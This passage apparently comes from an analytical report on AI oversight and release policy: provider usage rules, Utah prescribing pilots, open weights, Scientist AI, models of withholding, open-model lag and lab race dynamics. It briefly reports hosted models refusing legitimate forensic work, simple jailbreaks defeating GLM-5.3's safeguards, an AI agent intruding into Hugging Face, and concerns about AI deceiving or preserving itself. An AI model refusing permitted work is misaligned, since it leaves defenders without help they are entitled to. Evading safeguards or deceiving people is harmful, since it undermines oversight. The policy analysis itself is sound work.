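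Anthropic tightened its rules at about the same time. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) had required human oversight of high-risk uses only where consumers saw the output, not in dealings between businesses. The *Usage Policy* now covers advice and decisions about individuals in areas such as medicine, credit and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone relies on it or puts it into effect.

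Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, also added controls for physical actions. If Claude steers a vehicle or operates dangerous machinery, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, but nobody has to approve each movement, which would be impossible at that speed. The machine must also go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and something other than the model must enforce limits on speed, force or dose. These limits are similar to the rule for trading firms, whose software must block orders above preset limits.

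Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is shorter. It bans automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in high-risk areas "without human supervision".

| Provider | What requires human involvement | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High-stakes actions in sensitive areas | OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners |
| Anthropic | High-risk advice and decisions about individuals | Some decisions wholly in the person's favour need no prior review |
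| Google | Decisions that materially harm individual rights | "Supervision" need not mean approving each decision |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules can lead to different results for the same program. Suppose an insurer wants software to pay simple claims overnight. Anthropic allows this if the software pays the claim in full and the law permits it, but a qualified person must review a rejection or partial payment. OpenAI's policy has no such exception, so it appears to require review of any payment that materially affects the customer. Anthropic's rule requires review of the decisions an insurer has the least reason to pay people to check, since a wrongly rejected customer may just give up. It does less to prevent fraud, which insurers already have a strong reason to look for.

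### What providers can enforce

A provider has the most control over its own products, because it writes the scaffold. It can make the software wait for approval before an agent buys something, whatever text the model produces. Users can still approve a request without reading it, and Anthropic's data on automatic approval suggest that many do.

Customers who use the API write their own scaffolds, so the provider can't make those scaffolds wait for approval. Anthropic can block certain subjects, warn a customer, or slow or end its access. But these measures work better against dangerous requests than against the lack of a reviewer, because Anthropic usually can't see whether a customer has one.

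Removing a model's ability to call functions would not prevent agent use either. OpenAI added function calling to its API in June 2023, when AutoGPT was already popular. AutoGPT read commands from the model's ordinary text output.

A lab could offer only a chat window and limit how many messages each person can send. This would make most agents impractical, but it would also shut out a hospital that wanted summaries of 10,000 records for its staff to check. The lab would give up most of its business customers to stop some of them from using agents.

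Providers can also use tiered access, in which people who pass more checks can do more with a model. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity with a government document before using some of its most advanced models through the API. It now also requires companies to get approval before giving others direct access to its models. Anthropic runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences that let approved users get adjusted safeguards.

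Identity checks make it harder for someone who has lost access to return under another name, but they don't show whether a verified customer has removed human approval. Anthropic therefore makes customers responsible for what their agents do. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids, for example, flooding crisis helplines, manipulating online polls and making unauthorised payments.

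These rules probably affect established companies most. An insurer has lawyers, a regulator and employees who might report it, so a written requirement for human review gives it a good reason to keep its reviewers. A small firm that expects nobody to notice has less reason to comply. Even a careful insurer may comply only on paper, using reviewers who approve everything.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

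Utah has let companies introduce autonomous prescribing in stages, under state supervision. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. Patients pay $4.99 a month, provide their medical history and upload photos of their faces. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes three stages of physician review. Doctors first review the prescriptions of 100 patients before these go to a pharmacy. For about the next 500 patients, they review prescriptions after the system has issued them. Oversight is lighter in the third stage.

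For the first 100 patients, the system is used as a tool. After that it is used as an agent, because treatment begins without a doctor being asked, though a doctor who finds a mistake can stop it. The state also limits the possible harm. The system can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, patients check in every week, and those who don't improve see a clinician. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports.

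Another Utah pilot reduces doctors' review only if they agree with the system often enough. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* sets out the conditions for Legion, a company whose system handles prescription renewals. A doctor must review the first 250 requests in advance and agree with the system on more than 98% of them (at most four disagreements). Doctors then review the next 1,000 requests afterwards and must agree on more than 99% (at most nine disagreements). If Legion passes, they check only a random sample each month.

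Such tests can show that a system is often wrong, but they can easily miss rare mistakes. If each prescription independently has a probability p of being dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous ones among n patients is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% of prescriptions were dangerous, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients. Even after 600 patients without one, a rate of one in 200 would be hard to rule out. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for a drug that can kill. Nolla says it tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which helps if those cases resembled its real patients. Agreement rates may also overstate a system's accuracy if doctors see its recommendation before forming their own opinion.

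Some Utah doctors have objected to this approach. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic's earlier renewal pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that doctors in that pilot check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug and then about 10% at random. *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the American consumer group Public Citizen, objected that renewals are not routine paperwork. A doctor may have to notice that a blood test is overdue or that a patient has started another drug. This is a good objection to treating all renewals alike, and the 10% sample leaves about 90% of renewals after the first 250 without a doctor's check.

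Utah can impose these stages because prescribing normally requires a licence. A company that wants an exemption has to accept the state's conditions, so it doesn't matter that the model's developer can't see whether a doctor approved a prescription. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms appear to rule out the later stages, since both companies require human review of medical decisions like these. A company would need an exception to those terms or a different model.

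### Why open weights defeat the provider's rules

One alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can run without an account that a provider could monitor or cut off. The developer's licence may forbid certain uses, and the developer can sue someone who breaks the terms, but usually it won't find out.

Safety training does little to keep a released model from being used as an agent, even if nobody undoes the training. It can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but most agent use involves harmless ones, such as looking up an order or sending an email. Because free scaffolds are already available, publishing a capable model's weights in practice means releasing it for agent use.

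Other organisations can still control what an agent running on an open-weight model does. A bank can require a customer to confirm each large payment, and a pharmacy can reject a prescription without valid authorisation. Courts can hold a company liable for its software, whichever model the software uses. These controls apply where the action takes effect, so they don't depend on the developer. They work only where someone has set them up, and an agent can do a lot of damage on its user's own computer without encountering any of them.

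### Banning autonomy, or building systems that only predict

Some researchers want to stop the most autonomous systems from being built at all. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. It defines fully autonomous systems as those that can write and run their own code without constraints set in advance, so its proposal would still allow more limited agents. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a massive Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other sources.

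A legal ban could stop companies from selling such systems, but the boundary would be hard to draw. Coding agents already write and run their own code, with access ranging from a locked test environment to full control of a user's computer. A ban would also be hard to enforce against individuals, who can build a basic scaffold in a few lines of code.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, worries that training AI to imitate people or win their approval could produce systems that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a different kind of model, "Scientist AI", which would learn to estimate what is true and explain the world without having goals in it. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

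It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. The system would take account of all plausible theories, weighted by their probability:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over the theories. Suppose the question is whether a drug will cure a patient. One theory has a 70% probability and predicts a 90% chance of a cure, while a rival has a 30% probability and predicts a 20% chance. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. A system that used only the likelier theory would give 90%, which is too confident.

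This is a more detailed version of what Karnofsky wanted from a tool, and the same objection applies. Anyone with a good predictor can write a scaffold that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, and carries out the one with the highest score. The whole system then acts as though it had a goal, even though the predictor has none. For example, a shop could use such a system to choose whichever response to a complaint is most likely to stop the customer from writing again, and the system might block his email address.

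Long tasks would be harder, but not hard enough to keep people from using the predictor as an agent. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans, far too many to score. A scaffold that chose one step at a time would need only 200 predictions, though it might miss the best plan. It could also use the predictor to choose among a few plans suggested by an ordinary language model.

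Scientist AI would not stop people from building agents, but it could still make those agents safer. A predictor without goals would have no reason to give false answers to protect itself or gain power. The remaining danger would come from the goals that people put into the scaffold, which are easier to inspect than goals hidden in a model's weights. The added safety depends on whether Bengio's team can train a very capable predictor that really has no goals.

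Bengio himself proposes putting Scientist AI in a scaffold, as a guardrail for other agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and the scaffold would block the action if the probability was too high. Claude Code's auto mode already uses a simpler check of this kind. Anthropic can build such a check into its own product, but someone who runs an agent on downloaded weights would have to choose to install it.

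## Whom does withholding a model delay?

When a lab withholds a model or just its weights from the public, it delays a few criminals, but also people who look after a hospital's computers or study how models work. How long each of them waits depends on their substitutes, meaning other ways to get about the same capability, such as using a rival's model, copying the model or stealing it.

### The case for withholding

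A lab can publish a model later, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Suppose publishing a model would be worth £10 million a month to the public, with a 5% chance that criminals would use it to do £2 billion of damage. The lab expects six months of monitored use to show whether the danger is real. Publishing at once means an expected loss of £100 million, while waiting costs £60 million in lost benefits, so the lab should wait. If the chance were 2%, the expected loss would be £40 million and the lab should publish.

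This calculation assumes that nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, and that six months is long enough to reveal the danger. The second assumption is doubtful. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation is a reason for caution, but alone it would justify withholding every model forever.

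Waiting also gives defenders time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the months before open-weight models catch up as "a preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards.

Finally, many people who would misuse a convenient model won't go to much trouble to get one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) gives a good example. People could fake sexual images of others with Photoshop long before AI image generators existed, but it took skill. Once someone has retrained an open image model to depict a particular person, non-experts can do it easily, and people have used such models to make vast numbers of these images. Photoshop was an adequate substitute only for people with the skill to use it.

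### The case against

The attackers who worry governments most are also the ones best able to get around a restriction. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes that a state agency or a criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, use a foreign model, or distil its own from the restricted model's outputs. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software usually can't do any of this.

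Even a model that anyone can pay for may be unavailable to defenders when they need it. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. This is only one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. But the company still recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards, and that defenders have a vetted model of their own ready for such cases.

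Researchers lose access too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire hosted models, so other scientists can't repeat experiments on them. Safety filters also block some legitimate work, such as simulating how people behave online, including how they abuse each other.

A developer that keeps the weights also gains power, because it alone decides what counts as acceptable behaviour for a system that many other products may depend on. Outsiders must rely largely on its word about what the model can do. If most products use the same few models, one flaw can affect all of them, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws in widely used processors affected computers everywhere.

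Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge limits to how much open weights would help. Publishing weights doesn't reveal what data a developer trained on, ensure that anyone will investigate, or reduce the power of the few companies that supply AI chips.

Scrutiny requires giving deep access to some outsiders, but not to everyone. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) therefore consider other ways to achieve the aims of open source. For example, a lab could let auditors and universities inspect the weights, but that would not help the volunteer programmer, who needs to use the model himself.

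### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

The dispute over GPT-2 prompted a more systematic attempt to answer this question. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research leads to more misuse or less, setting aside the scientific and economic benefits of publication.

Among attackers, publication helps those of middling ability most. The most capable could discover the same thing themselves, and the least capable can't use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what researchers publish. A paper with a new idea mostly helps skilled teams, while trained weights help people who could never afford to train the model.

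How much publication helps defenders depends partly on whether a remedy exists and how hard it is to spread. A programmer can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and millions of computers then install the fix automatically. But when a researcher published a way in 2003 to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Publication hardly helps defenders against nuclear weapons, since knowing the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

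Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI was often more like locks than software, because many misuses exploit ordinary social habits. They described criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can stop them from doing so. Programs that detect AI output are of limited help, because attackers can discard whatever the detector catches and use the rest. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

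By 2026 the most pressing worry was AI that attacks software. Their framework looks most favourable to defenders there, but fixes still take time to reach users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a fix before users receive the update. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported experiments in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, used such fixes to work out attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. One attack cost about $1,000 in computing and could let an attacker read files on the computer of anyone who merely loaded a web page.

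Shevlane and Dafoe had warned that defensive knowledge can sometimes help attackers in this way. But software makers can deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, so attackers may not keep this advantage.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web searches and other existing technology. A model that explains how to culture a virus adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

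In their procedure, the assessor first names the threat and the people behind it, then examines the existing risk and the existing defences. The next steps are to look for evidence that open models make things worse, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state what remains uncertain. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, and only one covered every step. The discussion of cyberattacks by Seger and colleagues, for instance, did not establish how large the risk already was. Studies with such gaps do not show on their own that open models increase risk, though the fears they describe may still be right.

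Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks in early 2024. They knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for software flaws, and they rated the marginal risk as low. That rating is now out of date. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks without human help. The method is still sound, since new facts change only its answer. The 2024 rating also explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, which is an argument for giving them those tools first.

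A more serious problem is that the baseline risk rises with every release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog slowly. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10%, none looks alarming, but together they multiply it by about 2.6. The report recommends first deciding how much risk is tolerable, then comparing each increase with that level.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good principle for setting rules, but a lab deciding whether to publish next week also needs to know what its own decision will change, and marginal risk is the better guide to that.

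### Commey's three groups

Commey's paper turns the argument about substitutes into a mathematical model. It concerns a lab that has finished a model useful for both attack and defence. Strong adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes. Defenders, spread across many organisations, can also look but may have fewer routes. Casual attackers use whatever is easy to get. The lab has four options:

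- keep control, through an API or a programme for approved users
- give the model to selected defenders, then publish the weights after a set time
- publish the weights at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove
- publish the weights at once with hardly any restrictions

Commey assumes that if the lab keeps control, strong adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for a substitute, which they get at a constant rate. At a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt). His baseline rates, which are illustrative rather than measured, are 0.95 for strong adversaries, an average wait of a little over a year, and 0.70 for defenders, an average of about 17 months.

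Publishing the weights gives everyone the model immediately. What this adds for a group by a given date is the chance that it would otherwise still be waiting, multiplied by q, the usefulness of the model to that group:

gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

With equal usefulness, the baseline rates give these gains as a share of the capability's full value:

| Time since release | Strong adversaries | Defenders | Casual attackers with no substitute |
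|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | 100% |

After a year, most strong adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, so release adds 39% of the full value for them. Defenders gain more because half of them would still lack a substitute. Release helps defenders more at any date, provided that adversaries find substitutes faster and the model is equally useful to both groups.

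The second condition easily fails. In Commey's own baseline, the model is slightly more useful for attack (q = 1.10) than for defence (q = 0.95). With those values, defenders' lead at one year shrinks to 0.47 against 0.43, and strong adversaries gain more than defenders for roughly the first seven months.

Even if release helps defenders more than strong adversaries, it may leave the public worse off. Suppose the full capability would prevent 100 units of harm if defenders had it and cause 100 if strong adversaries had it. At the one-year mark, release prevents 50 units and causes 39, for a net benefit of 11. But casual attackers have gained the whole capability, and if they can do more than 11 units of harm with it, release does more harm than good. This calculation leaves out any permanent damage from weights that nobody can recall, which would count against release, and the benefits for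 privacy, competition and research, which would count in its favor.

Commey includes all these effects in a computer version of the model. With his baseline numbers, the best policy is to give selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years. Publishing at once with safeguards is a close second, controlled access is well behind, and releasing the weights with almost no restrictions is last. The exact length of the head start means little, because he capped it at two years and the best value fell near that limit.

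Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first policy in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. When he widened the input ranges, controlled access rose to 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for open weights with safeguards. As he warns, these shares are not probabilities, because they depend on which input values he chose to try.

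Controlled access wins 25.3% of cases when adversaries are in the slowest quarter of the range and 12.9% when they are in the fastest. As casual misuse goes from its lowest quarter to its highest, that share rises from 2.5% to 38.2%. So the familiar argument that serious attackers will get the language model anyway is relevant but, at least in this analysis, less important than how much harm everyone else would do with it.

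### Can defenders act in time?

Under the defender-first policy, selected defenders get the model early, but this protects nobody until they have found the flaws and tested and installed the fixes. The head start works as intended only if they finish before strong adversaries find a substitute for the model and before the lab publishes the weights.

Let μ be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which strong adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish in a brief interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt, and the chance that adversaries are still waiting then is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up over the whole window gives:

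P(success) = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would finish before adversaries if there were no time limit. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose defenders need six months on average (μ = 2), adversaries have Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, and the window lasts 0.17 years, or about two months. Defenders would win an unlimited race 68% of the time, but there is only a 39% chance that either side finishes within two months. Multiplied together, these give a success rate of about 27%. Changing one number at a time shows what matters:

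| Case | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Six months to deploy on average, two-month window | 27% |
| Adversaries find substitutes twice as fast | 25% |
| Adversaries never find a substitute | 29% |
| Defenders deploy twice as fast | 46% |
| Six-month window | 52% |
| One-year window | 64% |
| No deadline | 68% |

When a lab withholds a model only briefly, how fast adversaries can steal or copy it hardly matters, because defenders usually run out of time before that happens. A lab that gives defenders two months could do more by helping them install fixes faster, or by waiting longer, than by preventing every theft and copy.

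When the head start is long, the adversaries' speed limits its chance of success. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would succeed about as often.

The formula describes a single typical deployment. If 1,000 organisations each had a 27% chance of being protected in time, on average 270 of them would be. Whether that is a success depends on which organisations they are. Fixing a popular browser early protects its users even if most small firms never hear of the programme, but fixing one power station does not protect the one next to it.

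### Weak points in the model

The formula assumes a constant rate, which means adversaries are as likely to find a substitute in the first week as in the fiftieth. That may be reasonable for theft, but it is unrealistic for training a rival model, which takes months and so almost never succeeds in the first week. The formula therefore probably underrates short windows.

Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless. But a substitute can be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them, so a defender may have all they need while an attacker still has to wait for a better model.

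The baseline for defenders fits a restricted programme better than a public API. If anyone with a credit card can use the hosted model, most defenders can start at once rather than wait 17 months. They have to wait only if the price is too high, if their data must stay on site, or if the model refuses the work, as happened to Hugging Face. For a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI sold access to from late 2021 to nearly anyone, withholding the weights delayed far fewer defenders than the baseline implies.

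The baseline's assumption that safeguards on open weights deter 62% of casual misuse is also doubtful. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Zhipu AI, and someone would still have to look up an attack that worked in a test and try it. Even so, when a model's safeguards are this weak, the second and third lines of defence have to come from something other than those safeguards, and the difference between Commey's two kinds of open release may be small.

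Finally, "strong adversaries" covers very different attackers. Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A ransomware gang may have money and skill but want results this month, while an intelligence service can spend years on a theft. Giving both the same rate of 0.95 hides that a six-month delay might deter the gang but make no difference to the service.

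### How long substitutes have taken

The delays for GPT-2 were short. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, Zellers's team had built Grover by the end of May, and Leahy announced his copy in June. In August two master's students at Brown University published their own version, to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. OpenAI released the full model 264 days, or about nine months, after announcing it, but people who couldn't build a copy had to wait only about six months for the students' version.

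For GPT-3, the wait depended heavily on who was waiting:

| Substitute | Who could use it | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model from Huawei | Huawei | 11 |
| Jurassic-1, from AI21 Labs | Anyone, through an API | 14 |
| BLOOM | Anyone with a large computing cluster | 25 |
| Llama, from Meta | Anyone with a good graphics processor | 33 |

These models are only rough matches for GPT-3. BLOOM was often worse in English, while Meta reported that a version of Llama less than a tenth of GPT-3's size beat it on most tests. The pattern still fits Commey's idea that the groups wait different lengths of time. A very large company waited about a year, and a hobbyist who wanted to run such a model at home waited nearly three.

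According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), Meta announced Llama on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. By 3 March, a leak had made them available to everyone, including hobbyists. If a lab gives defenders early access to a model by handing over its weights, they may get only a week's head start.

In 2026 the usual substitute for a leading closed model is an open-weight model that another company publishes a few months later. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months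 on its own index in the first part of the year.

The lag seems longer for hacking. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry found a lag of six to seven months, using GLM-5.3 as the best open model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, also gives about seven months for a visual reasoning test based on assembling IKEA furniture.

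| Measure | Published | Lag of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| General capability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |

Public tests may overstate the ability of open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may tune their models to questions they can see. Even a lag of months can mean a large difference in ability. The US standards agency NIST found that the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, while Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model,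 completed 17. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible explanation. If so, keeping a model off public APIs slows rival developers as well as users, because the rivals have no outputs to copy.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use, which matters most to casual attackers. AISI put the cost of one long hacking test at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and at $1.19 for DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, which was less capable. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors to run Kimi K3, so a small charity or a lone criminal would have to rent access to someone else's copy.

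These releases contradict one of Commey's central assumptions, that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. When Moonshot publishes a model, everyone can download it on the same day. Strong adversaries lose much of their advantage over defenders, since neither group needs to steal or copy anything, and casual attackers now have a substitute too. If a comparable open model reliably appears after five months, nearly all of the effect of withholding a model falls within those months, and it makes little difference to what any of these groups can do a year later.

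The hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview followed roughly this schedule. Fasano and colleagues reported that an open-weight model with comparable strengths arrived within about five months of Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. At the earlier rates, defenders with five months would finish in time in about 48% of cases, or about 71% if they worked twice as fast. A lab couldn't guarantee them a longer head start, because it couldn't control when competitors released comparable models.

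## Can one lab hold back when its rivals do not?

A lab that withholds a model may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that releases a similar one. If two labs fear this, both may release models they would rather have withheld. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose Lab A and Lab B have each finished a model that needs six more months of safety work. Each lab can hold its model for that time or release it now. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each lab, counting its profits and anything else its managers care about.

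| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −4, B gets 6 |
| A releases | A gets 6, B gets −4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by holding but 6 by releasing, because it has the market to itself. If B releases, A gets −4 by holding, since its customers leave, but 0 by releasing. A therefore does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 0, although both would have got 4 if they had held. Their managers may care a great deal about safety, and that concern may account for most of the 4 each lab gets when both hold, but releasing is still each lab's better choice as long as the four outcomes stay in the same order.

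### More teams, more hostility, more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far labs in such a race would cut safety precautions. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

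A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has the same 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount raises that chance by the amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happen 1/n of the time. The gain and the loss balance when:

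s = μ/(e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability and where they know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
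|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely, and, surprisingly, so does more information. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind has good reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing can only choose a level of caution that makes sense on average. There are exceptions, such as when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

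The model describes one race with one winner, whereas real labs release a new model every few months. It also gives every team the same attitude to risk. When former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, they added a team, which usually raises the risk in this model. They defend the decision by arguing that a careful competitor can change how the others behave, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". The model does not include this effect.

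### How labs could change the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accepted that competition could push labs to neglect safety, but argued that these incentives can change. They pointed out that drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet generally don't compete by cutting back on safety. This is probably because regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them.

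The same remedy works in the example. Suppose courts or regulators make each lab that releases early bear 3 more of the harm it causes:

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −4, B gets 3 |
| A releases | A gets 3, B gets −4 | A gets −3, B gets −3 |

If B holds, A now does better to hold as well, with 4 instead of 3. Mutual restraint is stable, because neither lab gains by abandoning it. But if A expects B to release, it still prefers to release, since −3 is better than −4. What A does therefore depends on p, the probability it gives to B's holding. A holds if:

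4p − 4(1 − p) > 3p − 3(1 − p)

That is true whenever p is above 50%. With a smaller charge of 2.5, A would hold back only if it were more than 75% sure that B would too. With a charge above 4, A would hold back whatever it expected B to do.

Askell and her colleagues use this kind of comparison to show that labs are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more when they all hold back, lose less if a rival fails to cooperate, gain less by failing to cooperate themselves, and lose more if nobody cooperates. Cooperation is also more likely when labs face the same choice repeatedly. In the first table, B gains 2 by releasing while A holds. If A then releases in every later round, B loses 4 each time, so B does better to keep holding as long as the chance of another round is above one in three.

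This requires A to see what B has done. Rivals will notice a public release, but a lab can train a stronger model without their knowing. To trust each other, labs also need to know how carefully their rivals test their models, whereas Armstrong and his colleagues warned about labs knowing how good their rivals' models are. Labs can in principle share the first kind of information without the second, though this may be hard in practice.

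The larger difficulty is making labs bear the harm they cause. Askell and colleagues note that customers can't easily judge whether a complex model is safe, that much of the damage would fall on people who never bought it, and that a catastrophe could cost more than any company or insurer can pay. Labs can also move to another country. Industry schemes have a mixed record. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has done better than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, perhaps because a government regulator backs it and can impose penalties.

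### LaMDA, Claude and ChatGPT

In 2022 at least three companies had language models that could hold a convincing conversation. Google had announced its own, LaMDA, in 2021 but had shown the public only limited demonstrations. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Google's leaders told staff in December 2022 that they had to move "conservatively" because of the company's size and the "reputational risk". The leaders worried about answers that sounded right but were wrong.

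Google's position resembled the second table, because it expected to bear much of the harm from a bad release. A smaller company with less reputation to lose was closer to the first. Google's fear was reasonable. In February 2023 it rushed out an advertisement for its chatbot Bard that contained an error about a space telescope, and the company's market value fell by about $100 billion in a day.

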